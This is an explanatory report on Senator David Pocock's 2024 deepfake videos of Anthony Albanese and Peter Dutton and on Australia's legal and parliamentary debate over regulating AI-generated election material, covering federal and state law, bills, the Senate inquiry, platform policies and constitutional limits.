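# Senator David Pocock's 2024 deepfakes of Albanese and Dutton, and Australia's debate over electoral deepfake laws

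## Australian election law and the push for a ban before September 2024

On 7 September 2024, independent senator David Pocock posted two AI-generated videos in which Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and Opposition Leader Peter Dutton appeared to support a total ban on gambling advertising. He said the videos were fake and used them to argue that parliament should ban generative AI (software that produces new text, images, audio or video from instructions and examples) in election material before the next federal election. The videos drew attention to a gap in federal law, which let campaigners attribute invented words to an opponent as long as they named themselves as the source.

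Pocock represents the Australian Capital Territory (ACT), which contains Canberra, and captained Australia's rugby union team before he won his seat in 2022. He sits on the crossbench, the members of parliament who belong to neither the government nor the opposition. In *Time running out to protect our democracy from lies and AI*, the statement that followed the videos, Pocock says he helped initiate the Senate's inquiry into AI. He was also a member of the committee that ran it, the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (the Senate AI committee).

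A deepfake is an image, audio clip or video made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. A law against the technique would cover material with very different purposes. The Australian Electoral Commission (AEC), the independent body that runs federal elections, notes in *AI & elections* that many deepfakes make a point or are obvious satire, while others could lead voters to believe in an event that never happened.

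### What federal law covered

Two provisions of the *Commonwealth Electoral Act 1918* (the Electoral Act) were relevant to deepfakes. Section 321D requires certain electoral material to carry an authorisation, a statement of who is responsible for it. The section covers paid electoral advertisements, leaflets, posters, how-to-vote cards and similar items, and electoral matter that parties, candidates, sitting members and certain campaign groups communicate (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). The statement must give a name and, depending on the format, an address or a town. If it is missing or wrong, the responsible person faces a civil penalty of up to 120 penalty units, the unit in which Commonwealth law sets fines. A private citizen who makes a deepfake and posts it without paying for promotion generally does not have to include an authorisation.

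The section's stated aim is to let voters know who is speaking to them and to make those speakers accountable and traceable. It does not address whether the material is true.

Section 329 regulates content, but only narrowly. It makes it an offence to publish material that is likely to mislead voters "in relation to the casting of a vote", and it applies only from the issue of the writ, the formal order for an election, until the polls close. An individual faces up to three years in prison, a fine of 100 penalty units, or both. The courts have read the quoted phrase narrowly. The Australian Electoral Commission (AEC)'s *Misleading or deceptive electoral advertisement and other communications* (2023) traces that reading to a 1981 High Court case, *Evans v Crichton-Browne*, and to a 2010 Federal Court decision which held that the offence concerns the process of casting a vote, not the political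 judgment behind it. Within that scope, the Federal Court applied a strict test in *Garbett v Liu* (2019), holding that a real chance of misleading any elector, even a gullible or naive one, is enough. The case concerned Mandarin-language signs that told voters the correct way to vote was to put one party first. The signs were in the AEC's purple and white and were placed beside the AEC's own signs.

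If a party posted a fake video in the last week of a campaign showing a rival leader promising to cut the age pension, section 321D would require only that the video carry the party's name, its town and the name of the official who approved it. Leaving out those details would break the law, but so would leaving them out of a genuine recording. Section 329 would not apply in either case, because the lie is about whom to vote for. If the fake leader instead told supporters that a single tick on the House of Representatives ballot paper was enough, publishing the video would very likely be an offence under section 329. Voters must number every candidate, so anyone who believed the video might cast a vote that could not count. Section 329 would not cover the same video if it were published a month before the writ was issued.

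A politician depicted in a deepfake had some private remedies. Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on democracy*, a chapter of the Senate AI committee's interim report, mentions actions in tort and intellectual property law to have a deepfake taken down or to recover damages. These require the victim to go to court, which is a slow way to respond to a video released two days before a poll.

### The South Australian and ACT models

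Most of the campaign for federal change was at first about lying in general and later included AI. Its model was truth in political advertising laws, which prohibit factual claims in election advertising that are inaccurate and misleading to a material extent. South Australia has had such a law since 1985, and the ACT passed one in 2020 that took effect in 2021.

In both places the offence covers only advertising statements that purport to be fact, so it does not apply to opinions or predictions. A rival party, a candidate or a member of the public can complain to the electoral commissioner, who decides whether the advertisement breaches the law. The commissioner can then ask the advertiser to withdraw it and publish a retraction, and can go to the Supreme Court if the advertiser refuses. A court can also impose a fine, which in South Australia can be up to $5,000 for a person and $25,000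 for a company. The accused has a defence if they took no part in deciding the content and could not reasonably have known that it was misleading.

A 2024 interim report on how well the state's law works, commissioned by the Susan McKinnon Foundation, drew on interviews with politicians, party officials, electoral commissioners and civil society groups. It found that South Australian parties now have lawyers check the wording of their advertisements before release, and that they generally comply when the commissioner asks for a retraction. In 2022 one party refused on a senior barrister's advice, which interviewees regarded as unprecedented. The South Australians interviewed all said the law had not chilled free speech or damaged the commission's reputation for impartiality. They also said parties had used complaints in the 2018 and 2022 campaigns to distract opponents and to publicise findings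 against them. Electoral commissioners elsewhere were wary of taking on the same role because they feared for their own neutrality.

This is good evidence about the habits of campaign professionals, but it cannot show whether South Australian voters are deceived less often than other Australians. Supporters can draw little from it on deepfakes, since several interviewees doubted that the South Australian law was fit to deal with AI. A fake video of a leader announcing a policy might well count as an inaccurate statement of fact, but the law's wording dates from 1985 and does not mention impersonation. The first election under the ACT law was not due until October 2024, after Pocock posted his videos.

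### The federal bills

In 1984 the Commonwealth parliament made it an offence to publish an electoral advertisement containing a statement that was untrue, or that was misleading or deceptive or likely to be so. It repealed the provision eight months later, after a parliamentary committee worried about how to separate facts from opinions and predictions, the burden on publishers, and candidates misusing interim injunctions. These objections have recurred in various forms ever since.

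Deepfakes entered the federal debate in August 2021, when Zali Steggall (2021), the independent member for Warringah in Sydney, announced her "Stop the Lies" bill. She said it followed the South Australian and ACT laws and would also deal with deepfakes by banning the impersonation of candidates. The official summary in Parliament of Australia's *Commonwealth Electoral Amendment (Stop the Lies) Bill 2021* (2021) describes a ban on parties, candidates and campaigners impersonating another candidate or passing off material as that candidate's. The bill also went further than the state and territory laws it followed by covering statements that were misleading *or* deceptive, where South Australia requires a statement to be both inaccurate and misleading, and by allowing the electoral commissioner to publish a correction directly.

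Unlike later proposals, Steggall's bill had the advantage of targeting false attribution regardless of the tool used to produce it. A skilled voice actor would have been as liable as someone with a cloning program, and a party could still have used AI to draw a cartoon. The bill never came to a vote and lapsed in April 2022, when parliament was dissolved for the election.

Steggall tried again that year with a version that also covered referendums and, Crikey reported, added a defence for people accused of breaching it. Mumbrella's *New bill tabled to bring 'much-needed accountability' to political advertising* records a further attempt. Labor, in government since May 2022, had by then also promised truth in political advertising laws before the next election. In 2023 the Joint Standing Committee on Electoral Matters (the Electoral Matters Committee), which reviews each federal election,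 recommended that the government develop them with the South Australian law in mind. Coalition members of the committee disagreed, although Dutton gave the idea in-principle support in March 2024.

On 25 March 2024 the crossbench introduced two closely related bills. Kate Chaney, the independent member for Curtin in Perth, brought one to the House of Representatives, and Pocock brought the other to the Senate with Jacqui Lambie, Lidia Thorpe and Larissa Waters. Both were broad packages that covered truth in advertising alongside donations, government advertising, postal voting and the position of independents. According to the *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Fair and Transparent Elections) Bill 2024 Explanatory Memorandum* (2024), which Chaney circulated, the truth in advertising part would prohibit misleading or deceptive electoral matter in the same terms as Steggall's 2022 bill. Neither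 the memorandum's list of measures nor the summary of the senators' version in Parliament of Australia's *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Fair and Transparent Elections) Bill 2024 (No. 2)* (2024) includes a measure on AI. The general prohibition might have covered a deceptive deepfake, but neither bill proposed a ban on AI in election material.

That does not fit well with Pocock's claim in September that independents had been pushing to ban AI in election materials "since before the last election". Steggall had tried to outlaw deepfake impersonation before that election, but a ban on the technology itself is broader and became a prominent crossbench demand only in May 2024. Neither bill had become law when Pocock made his videos. The Senate debated Pocock's bill on 4 July 2024 and took it no further.

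### The warnings of 2024

The emphasis changed at the Senate AI committee's first hearing, on 20 May 2024. Tom Rogers, then the electoral commissioner, had already told the committee in writing that the Australian Electoral Commission (AEC) had only limited powers if someone used AI to disrupt a federal election. The commission's *AEC Submission to the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) listed recent cases abroad, including a New Hampshire robocall that reportedly cloned Joe Biden's voice and urged voters to skip the primary. The commission wrote that without a duty to label AI material, it would depend on others to identify it. It also warned that the committee's recommendations were unlikely to be in place before the next election.

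At the hearing, Rogers said that the AEC had neither the legislative tools nor the technical capability to "deter, detect, or then adequately deal with" false AI content about the election process. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Opening Statement* (2024) shows that he meant fakes about where to vote, how to cast a formal vote and whether the count could be trusted, the area in which the AEC does have a role.

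The Canberra Times' *AEC powerless to stop deepfake calls* reports that a questioner asked Rogers about a hypothetical barrage of robocalls in marginal seats on the eve of the poll, misrepresenting the Coalition's policies in a voice indistinguishable from Dutton's. Rogers said such calls would not breach the Electoral Act if they were properly authorised, and that changing this was a matter for parliament. The scenario was close to the one Pocock would later stage.

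Supporters of a ban have relied heavily on this evidence, which establishes the gap but not that a ban is the right way to close it. InDaily's *AI warning for next federal election* (2024) reported that Rogers did not call for a blanket ban. His opening statement listed additional legislation as one option, alongside a national digital literacy campaign, voluntary or binding codes for technology companies, compulsory watermarks on electoral content made with AI, and voluntary codes of conduct for parties and candidates.

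Pocock and Chaney wrote to Don Farrell, the minister responsible for electoral law, and Ed Husic, the minister for industry and science. They asked for the government's new AI expert group to urgently examine how to stop politicians, candidates and third parties from deliberately spreading misinformation during campaigns. They also asked for a ban on any AI-generated image, audio or other material during an election campaign, in force before the next election. In *Democracy at risk* (2024), which summarises press coverage of the letter, Chaney says that truth in political advertising could follow existing models, but that AI raised problems of its own and time was running out.

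Pocock and Chaney often cited South Korea, which had banned deepfakes in campaigning for the 90 days before its April 2024 election. Its election commission reportedly found 388 items in breach. That ban was aimed at deepfakes, but the wording of the Pocock–Chaney letter would also have covered an AI-drawn background on a leaflet or a synthetic voice reading a candidate's real policy in Vietnamese. The AEC counts translation among the possible benefits of AI in elections, and notes that campaigners with little money say the technology helps them reach voters. A blanket rule is easier to state than a test of deception, and perhaps easier to apply in the last week of a campaign, when there is little time to argue about what a video implies, but it also forbids a lot of material that deceives nobody.

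In July 2024, ahead of a state election due in October, Queensland's opposition, the Liberal National Party, posted an AI-generated video on TikTok of the state's Labor premier, Steven Miles, dancing. The caption contrasted rising rents and power bills with Miles's own light-hearted posts on the platform. The post carried a label saying that the video was AI-generated, so a labelling rule would probably have allowed it, but a ban like the one Pocock and Chaney wanted for federal campaigns would have prohibited it. Miles called the video a turning point for democracy, arguing that people had learned to distrust doctored photographs but still tended to believe video. He said Labor would not use AI-generated advertisements of that kind against its opponents.

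## The two videos and the responses to them

In the first video, a fake Albanese stands in a courtyard at Parliament House where politicians often make announcements. In Albanese's usual sombre manner, he says his government will phase in a total ban on gambling advertising over three years to "protect the next generation of Australians". In the second, a fake Dutton promises the Coalition's full support for the government's legislation. He appears to be in the Coalition's party room, where the real Dutton regularly held press conferences. In *Pocock makes deepfakes of PM and Dutton*, a report for the Canberra news site Riotact, Johnson (2024) thought the clips would easily convince many voters, but noted that the words did not always flow naturally and that a discerning viewer might recognise phrases from each leader's earlier appearances.

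Opinions differed on how convincing the videos were, sometimes within a single source. Johnson's opinion column from the same day, *It shouldn't be too hard to outlaw political AI deepfakes* (2024), called them crudely made but still good enough to fool far too many people. *David Pocock vs AI* (2025), an episode of the news podcast 7am, opens by describing the Albanese clip as "designed specifically to deceive", but the host later tells Pocock that the videos "were obviously fake". The host also says they appeared during the last election campaign, although Pocock posted them almost eight months before the May 2025 vote.

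Pocock posted the videos on Instagram with his own commentary. In *Senator renews calls for AI ban in election campaigning*, a report for the news agency Australian Associated Press (AAP), Barton quotes him as saying at the beginning of the posts, "I can't believe what I've just seen," and then, "That video is fake." The wording suggests that viewers had already watched at least part of the clip by then. A spoken disclosure is harder to miss than a small caption, but someone could probably have extracted the fake footage and reposted it without Pocock's explanation.

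Little is publicly known about how Pocock had the videos produced. The description of The Guardian's podcast *David Pocock on the threat of election deepfakes* (2024) says he "commissioned" them, which suggests that somebody else did the technical work. Johnson reports that Pocock called them "pretty low budget" and warned that people with malicious intent could make far better ones. Neither source names the maker or the software, or gives the production time or cost.

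### Why gambling advertising

In June 2023 a parliamentary committee chaired by the Labor MP Peta Murphy had recommended a comprehensive ban on advertising for online gambling, phased in over three years. The government had been prepared to support only a partial ban. The fake Albanese's timetable matched the committee's, which made the announcement more believable to anyone who vaguely remembered the inquiry.

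The scripts credited both leaders with a policy that many of their critics wanted, and did not smear either man. Viewers who learned that the clips were fake also learned that neither leader had promised the policy, which let Pocock draw attention to gambling reform as well as to AI. Johnson wrote in a column that the subject was timely because the major parties seemed unwilling to confront the gambling lobby. One reader who commented on Johnson's news report joked that Albanese "never commits to anything", so the video was obviously a deepfake.

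In 2026 the government and the opposition reached a real agreement, narrower than the one in the videos, to tighten restrictions on gambling advertisements on television and radio. The Brisbane radio station 4BC called the arrangement "uncharacteristic" in *How Albanese and Coalition cut Senate deal on gambling ads*.

### Was there really no law against them?

Pocock told his viewers that there were "currently no laws about making videos like that". This was true of federal election law, because the Electoral Act regulates what people publish and does not restrict making a fake video.

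Publishing the videos with Pocock's explanation was also lawful, subject at most to the authorisation rule in section 321D. That rule applies to a sitting senator's electoral matter, which the Act defines as material whose dominant purpose is to influence how people vote. Pocock could have argued that his posts were mainly meant to persuade parliament to change the law. If they were electoral matter, he only had to include his authorisation details. Section 329, which makes it an offence to mislead voters about casting a vote, did not apply because no election period had begun and because a promise about gambling advertising is unrelated to filling in a ballot paper.

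Removing the disclosure would have made little legal difference, even during a campaign. The Albanese clip would still have been about a policy, and neither section requires anyone to tell viewers that footage is fake. The Australian Electoral Commission tells campaigners that they "may opt" to disclose their use of AI, so Pocock's warning was voluntary.

Pocock's statement was too broad if read as a claim about Australian law in general. A politician depicted in a fake could try to sue, and the truth in political advertising laws in South Australia and the ACT might have covered a similar video in one of their own elections. The same applies to the claim by Accountability Round Table (2024), an integrity group, that Australia had "no actual laws" against deepfakes in a political campaign, which it made in a notice for a talk by Tom Rogers of the AEC. The federal parliament had also just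 shown that it could legislate on deepfakes by passing a bill on 21 August 2024 that strengthened the offences for sharing sexually explicit material, including AI-generated material, without consent. Johnson asked in the column why the government could not be as decisive about elections.

### The political and media response

A spokesperson for Don Farrell told Johnson that the government was considering advice from the AEC, and said of AI, "This is not technology that we can stop." Australians, the spokesperson added, needed some protection from "deliberately false information and content". The spokesperson did not commit the government to a ban or a deadline. The emphasis on deliberate falsehood suggested a rule against deception, whereas Pocock wanted to keep generative AI out of election material altogether.

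Johnson's report quotes neither Albanese nor Dutton. Their parties had already posted similar videos. Queensland's Liberal National Party posted its dancing video of Steven Miles in July, and The New Daily (2024) noted that federal Labor's TikTok account had posted one of Dutton in the same format in June. Toby Walsh, chief scientist at the University of New South Wales's AI institute, told the outlet that AI-generated content needed legal and regulatory barriers.

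The Coalition's free-speech objections appeared the following month in the Senate AI committee's interim report. *Dissenting report*, by Coalition senators McGrath and Reynolds, does not mention Pocock's videos. The senators argued that telling truth from opinion and falsehood is "an inherently subjective process" best left to the public, and that civil society, not the government, should hold people to account for false statements. They said they would welcome a review of possible rules on political deepfakes but would oppose a rushed law, especially one that restricted speech.

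Their argument works well for a disputed claim about what a rival's budget would do to hospitals. It is weaker for Pocock's videos, because a regulator could determine, without taking sides on gambling policy, whether Albanese spoke certain words in a courtyard. The regulator would still have to decide, for example, whether a clip was an obvious joke and how much editing made a recording a fake.

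The AEC's position gave Pocock less support than his statement implied. He quoted Rogers's May warning about the AEC's lack of tools, and noted that Rogers had repeated his warnings that same day. But the May warning was about fakes concerning voting itself, and Pocock's videos were about a policy. iTnews' *AEC checks Meta AI's handling of election questions* reported in May 2024 that Rogers did not want the AEC to police fakes of that kind, and he told the committee that doing so created "a real risk of ruining the AEC's neutrality". According to Dudley-Nicholson's *Voters should be warned about AI-generated election ads*, he preferred at the time a clear warning on all AI-generated election material, and Pocock's videos included a spoken one.

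In an assessment published in January 2025 for the coming election, the AEC told voters that political deepfakes were not illegal and that in many cases campaigners were unlikely to use them unethically. It added that deception was a greater concern than when campaigners had fewer, less sophisticated tools. Pocock cited his fake video again that month while pressing the government to act, according to Kate Chaney's *Crossbenchers urge Labor to act immediately on deepfakes and misinformation* (2025), a summary of press coverage.

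In the column, Johnson strongly supported Pocock, calling for "huge penalties" and arguing that after a fake like this in a campaign, the leaders might need a great many media appearances to convince voters of the truth. Criticism of the method was mild. A University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025) grouped the videos with a fake of the Greens senator David Shoebridge that the ABC, the national broadcaster, had commissioned as a cautionary tale. In that video, a fake Shoebridge with an American accent advocated legalising cannabis. UTS said such examples might seem like harmless fun but create uncertainty and may influence public opinion and erode trust.

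That concern applies even to an honest demonstration. Someone who learns that a realistic announcement by the prime minister was fake may reasonably doubt the next one more, even though it could be real. The ABC told the Senate AI committee in its submission that wrongdoers can benefit from this doubt by dismissing well-founded accusations as fake, which it called the "liar's dividend". Pocock's videos may have added slightly to that doubt, but any public warning about deepfakes does too, including the AEC's.

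### What the videos could prove

The videos were good evidence of the gap in the law, since Pocock published them openly and the Electoral Act did not prohibit it. They were weaker evidence that deepfakes were easy to make. *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, published with the committee's interim report, says realistic fakes could now be made "instantly with minimal effort or expertise" and were often indistinguishable to the naked eye. Pocock's own videos had visible flaws, and he appears to have commissioned them from someone else. They support the more modest claim that one senator with a small budget could obtain passable fakes of the country's two most prominent politicians.

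Other evidence soon supported the broader claim. *Anthony Albanese video manipulated in AI scam* (Driver, 2024), an AAP fact-check published in November 2024, described scammers who altered real footage of Albanese so that he appeared to promote an investment scheme. They added an AI imitation of his voice and adjusted his lips to match, and they had no reason to reveal that the video was fake.

Pocock's videos could not show how many people would fall for a deepfake, because he told viewers that the clips were fake. To measure that, a researcher would have to show a representative group of voters a clip without disclosing that it was fake, mix in genuine footage, and ask which announcements were real. The researcher would also have to compare voting intentions to see whether the fake changed anyone's vote. Johnson's prediction that many voters would believe the videos was a reporter's judgement,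 and the column went further by claiming that Pocock had shown how easily fraudulent AI could win or lose an election.

Giannini's *Real or fake?* reports that before the 2025 election, AAP informally tested MPs from several parties by showing them deepfakes of their own leaders announcing false policies. The MPs knew that AAP was testing them and spotted the fakes, helped by lip movements or by knowing the leader well, but all of them worried that the public would not. Graham Perrett, a Labor MP, guessed that two, three or four people in ten would think the Albanese clip was genuine. The fakes became more convincing when AAP lowered the video quality to match social media posts or used the audio alone, so someone watching on a phone may miss a flaw that a journalist notices on a large screen.

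Some Australians have since believed AI-generated political videos. Summers, in *Fake parliament clips stir up concern over contentious policies*, an AAP fact-check from September 2026, found that Facebook spammers were fooling people with clips of invented MPs raising contentious issues in parliament. AAP FactCheck's *AI errors reveal fake 'vox pop' interviews* describes similar videos of invented members of the public discussing politics in the street, which many commenters appeared to think were real. Comments cannot show what share of viewers believed a clip, but they are better evidence of deception than Pocock's demonstration, because he disclosed that his videos were fake. A law against impersonating real people would not cover either set of videos, but a ban on all generative AI in election material might, if the videos counted as election material.

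There is even less evidence that deepfakes change votes. The AEC says that AI's effect on elections is hard to quantify and that there is no evidence so far that it has decided a result. Pocock told the 7am podcast in November 2025 that deepfakes "didn't seem to play a part" in that year's federal election.

A deepfake released during an election could be more dangerous than Pocock's videos, which appeared on a Saturday with no election under way, when reporters could easily check with the leaders' offices. The committee's interim report quotes the legal scholar Andrew Ray, who warned that Australia's longer early-voting periods make it very hard for a politician to answer a deepfake before some people have voted. The Nationals senator Ross Cadell gave AAP the example of a deepfake of a candidate conceding defeat, released the night before polling day.

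### The platforms

It is unclear whether Meta, which owns Instagram, labelled or restricted Pocock's posts. Neither Johnson nor Barton mentions any action by a platform. The Parliament of Australia's *Additional Documents*, a list of material the Senate AI committee received, shows that Meta answered written questions from Pocock on 18 September, eleven days after he posted the videos.

Meta told the committee that it might add a visible label to content that created "a particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public" on an important matter, according to the Parliament of Australia's chapter on AI and democracy. Pocock's videos hardly met that standard while his explanation was attached. The Albanese clip might well have met it if posted on its own in the last days of a campaign, but Meta still had wide discretion because it said only that it "may" act. Meta also required some advertisements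 about elections, politics or social issues to disclose AI-generated material.

Google required election advertisements to carry a prominent notice if they contained AI-generated or digitally altered material. It told the committee that it removed deepfakes "robustly and rapidly", and that its chatbot, Gemini, did not answer questions on some election topics and sent users to Google's search engine instead. Unlike section 321D, rules for advertisements do not cover a politician's unpaid posts.

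The companies also emphasised watermarking, which embeds a signal in AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. Google said it was committed to watermarking the output of its own products, and Microsoft said it was "actively exploring" the technique. An invisible watermark helps a casual viewer only if the platform detects it and displays a notice, and people who want to deceive can use tools that do not add one. Susan Grantham, a social media researcher, told AAP that properly tagged AI content was not a problem if nobody was trying to deceive, but that the tags on platforms such as TikTok are so small that people scrolling quickly could miss them.

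Google, Meta and Microsoft were among twenty-five technology companies that signed a voluntary accord in February 2024 to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The advocacy group Reset.Tech told the committee that voluntary promises were hard to check, because nobody could compel the platforms to show Australian regulators how they handled the risks. The Centre for the Public Square, part of the think tank Per Capita, called an earlier voluntary code on disinformation ineffectual. Walsh argued that deepfakes alone are not particularly harmful and that the damage comes when platforms "put them in front of millions of eyeballs". On that view, a law aimed only at a video's maker does not address the platforms' role in spreading it.

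Countryman's *Electoral Commission sounds alarm over faltering clampdown on misinformation* reports that Rogers had already said in evidence in May 2024 that social media companies had become less willing to remove content that the AEC thought might breach their own standards, including threats against its staff. Brissenden's *Democracy in danger* reports that he repeated the complaint to the Accountability Round Table on 1 October, saying the companies had behaved better at the 2022 election. Neither complaint was specifically about deepfakes of politicians, but both suggest that a candidate could not count on quick help from the platforms in the last days of a campaign.

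Pocock had experienced the problem himself during his rugby career, when advertisers used his photograph to sell products such as protein powder. He told 7am that his manager eventually got the social media company to remove the images, but that it had been "harder than it should have been". In November 2025 he said that people depicted in deepfakes still had no designated complaints process, and wished anyone who contacted Facebook or Instagram "good luck".

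By October 2026, Jeff Pope had taken over from Rogers at the AEC. In The Queenslander's *‘Biting heads off puppies’* (2026), Pope says AI is boosting misinformation and worsening threats against political figures, and that fixing the problem is not up to him alone.

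## From the Senate inquiry to the May 2025 election

The Senate AI committee published its interim report in October 2024, the month after Pocock posted the videos, and did not recommend banning political deepfakes before the next federal election. Its members thought attempts to spread AI disinformation during the campaign were almost certain. Even so, the first recommendation in Parliament of Australia's *Interim report* (2024) was for voluntary codes on watermarking and credentialling. Credentialling attaches a record to an image or video file showing who made it, when and with what tools. The committee also recommended a thorough review of mandatory codes for AI developers and platforms, and of bans on political deepfakes during election periods. It wanted parliament to legislate before the following federal election, due by 2028.

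According to the Parliament of Australia chapter on democracy, the committee was "unconvinced" that voluntary codes, its own stopgap, would ever be comprehensive or robust enough. It still preferred to wait because it thought there was too little time to design a ban properly. Nobody had worked out how to protect parody and educational uses, how a ban would fit with the Constitution, or who would enforce it, since the AEC did not want the job. The committee also wanted any scheme to have broad support across politics, which the Coalition could block.

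Most of the committee did not support even this cautious plan. AAP's *AI deepfake ads set to screen during federal election* reported that four of the six senators clashed over the report's content.

Pocock wanted parliament to ban all generative AI content in election material for the coming election, then review the ban and develop mandatory disclosure rules. He argued that Australia had held 47 federal elections without generative AI and could hold one more while parliament worked out proper safeguards. A temporary ban would have given parliament that time, whereas under the committee's plan the election would go ahead with voluntary codes at most. But parliament would have had only a few months to pass the broadest restriction proposed, with little study of its side effects.

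The Greens proposed something narrower. In *Additional comments from the Australian Greens*, Shoebridge called for a ban on AI-generated videos of candidates that would run from the issue of the writs until the day after the election, and expire when the new parliament began. It would exempt parody, satire, fair criticism, news reporting and legal proceedings. The ban would apply to "unauthorised" videos, which could mean videos made without the candidate's consent or videos without an authorisation statement. Only the first meaning would have closed the gap that Pocock had pointed out. Shoebridge probably intended that meaning, because he complained that a properly authorised fake was legal. The proposal also mentioned only video, so it might not have covered the fake Dutton robocalls that a questioner had raised with Rogers in May.

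The Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, did not oppose voluntary codes in principle, but wanted to see how the rules in different US states had worked at the November 2024 election before taking a final position. They strongly opposed designing AI rules to fit alongside truth in political advertising laws, because they rejected those laws altogether. This left Labor little room to negotiate, because the most obvious way to outlaw a deceptive deepfake was to treat it as a false statement of fact, and the senators did not want government bodies judging such statements.

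### South Korea's 90-day ban

Pocock said his proposal was consistent with South Korea's ban, which he and Chaney had often cited. In December 2023, South Korea had amended its Public Official Election Act to ban making, editing, distributing, screening or posting deepfakes for campaigning in the 90 days before the April 2024 election. According to local reports, authorities found 388 items and had them taken down. Edward Santow of the University of Technology Sydney told the committee that the approach had depended on changing the law, giving the regulator resources to enforce it, and working closely with social media companies to remove content quickly. An Australian ban would have needed all three, and the AEC had already told the committee that it lacked the technical capability and was finding platforms less cooperative.

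The figure of 388 is evidence that a well-resourced regulator can find and remove deepfakes in some quantity. It does not show how many deepfakes the authorities missed, how many of the 388 would have deceived anyone, or whether they were removed before most people had watched them.

Pocock also wrote that Santow, Reset.Tech and Per Capita supported the South Korean approach. The committee's chapter quotes Per Capita calling for strong restrictions around elections, while Reset.Tech suggests requiring AI platforms to stop people from making deepfakes of candidates. The chapter doesn't quote any of the three supporting a ban on all generative AI in election material.

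The 90-day period would have been awkward to copy in Australia because the prime minister chooses the date of a federal election and can announce it little more than a month ahead. Campaigners might not have known that a 90-day ban had started. The Greens' version avoided this by starting when the writs were issued, but it would not have covered the long unofficial campaign beforehand.

### The implied freedom

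Any of these laws could have faced a High Court challenge under the implied freedom of political communication. JWS (2025), a law firm, describes this freedom as Australia's only formal right to freedom of expression. However, it limits what parliaments can do and gives nobody a personal claim against, say, a platform that deletes a post. The High Court reasons that the Constitution requires voters to choose their representatives, and that voters cannot make a real choice unless they can exchange political information. A law that burdens this exchange therefore needs a justification.

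The court set out the basis of its test in *Lange v Australian Broadcasting Corporation* (1997) and developed it in *McCloy v New South Wales* (2015). A judge first asks whether the law effectively burdens political communication, as any restriction on campaign material probably would. The judge then asks whether the law's purpose is compatible with representative government. Protecting voters from fabricated statements attributed to candidates very likely is. Most of the argument would be about the final stage, whether the law is a proportionate way to achieve that purpose. Judges generally look for a rational connection between the law and its purpose, check whether an obvious and equally practical alternative would restrict speech less, and weigh the benefit against the burden.

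A total ban on generative AI would be the hardest to defend. A challenger could point out that it catches harmless uses such as translation, and that a deepfake ban or a labelling rule would restrict less speech. The court also set an unhelpful precedent in 1992, when it struck down a federal ban on political advertising on television and radio during election campaigns, even though the government argued that the ban would reduce corruption and the advantage of wealthy parties. Supporters of a total AI ban could reply that it restricts a tool and leaves every message available by other means, that it would last for only one election, and that it spares officials from judging a video's meaning two days before a poll. The last point is the best, because a narrower rule is a real alternative only if someone can enforce it in time.

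A ban limited to deceptive material is more likely to survive a constitutional challenge. In *Cameron v Becker* (1995), South Australia's Supreme Court upheld the state's truth in political advertising law against a challenge based on the implied freedom. That decision does not bind the High Court and predates the modern test, but it suggests that a law confined to false factual claims can be valid. But a regulator could mistake satire for deception, and a wrong order in the last week of a campaign could silence lawful criticism until after the vote. Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, told the committee that definitions would have to be precise and that the public would need to see how officials applied them.

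A labelling duty would restrict speech least, since campaigners could publish anything if they disclosed how they made it. It resembles the authorisation rule, which already requires campaigners to add information to their material. Critics can argue that dishonest people would omit the label, and that viewers would soon ignore a label that appeared on every edited image. Labels might also cast suspicion on honest material, such as a real speech with an AI-generated translation. These are good reasons to doubt that labels would work well, but a court would probably still uphold a carefully drafted rule because the burden is small. The High Court had not ruled on an electoral deepfake law, so all of these assessments are predictions.

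### The Electoral Communications Bill

On 18 November 2024 the government introduced a bill that would prohibit misleading material and require labelling. Patrick Gorman, the assistant minister to the prime minister, presented it straight after a separate electoral reform bill on political donations and spending (House of Representatives, 2024).

The *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Electoral Communications) Bill 2024* would have prohibited people from authorising certain electoral matter that was "inaccurate and misleading to a material extent", including deepfakes and other digitally modified matter (Parliament of Australia, 2024). Using AI would not have been an offence in itself. A fake video of a leader promising to cut the pension would have broken the rule because the leader never made the promise, and a skilled impersonator's recording could have broken it for the same reason.

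Brookes reported in *Govt’s election deepfake ban to ‘languish’ until 2026* that the labelling duty was broader, requiring campaigners to disclose material "substantially or entirely created or modified using digital technology" even if it misled nobody. That wording goes beyond AI and might have covered a heavily retouched photograph. The new rules would apply only to material that was meant to influence votes and already subject to the authorisation system, such as electoral advertisements, pamphlets and posters. The bill exempted opinion, satire, art, academic and educational work, professional news, and private or parliamentary communications.

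The government responded to the AEC's fears for its neutrality by proposing that a 15-member Electoral Communications Panel, led by a retired Federal Court judge, make the decisions. The panel would be part of the AEC but act independently of it. It would make initial decisions within two days and could ask whoever had authorised the material to change or remove it. If they refused, the panel would have to go to the Federal Court. Fines could reach $330,000, which is enough to matter to a major party and far more than South Australia's $25,000 maximum for companies.

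A decision within two days is quick by legal standards but could come too late for a deepfake released on the Friday before a Saturday election. The bill would also have ended the ban on broadcasting election advertisements in the last three days before a vote. The ban never applied to online advertising, so ending it would have treated media more equally, but it would also have allowed new claims on television and radio when opponents had the least chance to correct them.

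Pocock's videos would most likely have been lawful under the bill. Brookes describes the ban on deceptive deepfakes as applying during elections and referendums, and Pocock posted in September 2024, when no election was under way. The posts also may not have counted as electoral matter. Even during a campaign, the panel would have had to consider the whole post, including Pocock's statement that the footage was fake, and could have treated it as educational. If the labelling duty applied, his spoken warning might have satisfied it, depending on the wording the law required.

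If a party had authorised the same footage in a campaign without the warning, the breach would have been much clearer. But the bill probably would not have applied to an anonymous account that reposted the Albanese clip without paying to promote it, because the bill was aimed at people who authorise electoral matter. Pocock's proposal might have covered the anonymous repost if the clip counted as election material, but it would also have prohibited his demonstration in the same circumstances.

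### Why the bill lapsed

The prohibition was not due to start until 2026, so only the labelling duty could have applied at the 2025 election. On the day Gorman introduced the bills, Chaney (2024), in *Motion to refer Electoral Reform Bills to Inquiry*, asked the House to send both to a committee that would report by 3 March 2025. The government and the Coalition voted the inquiry down. Steggall predicted that Labor would let the communications bill "languish" because it did not want to be stopped from lying in its advertising.

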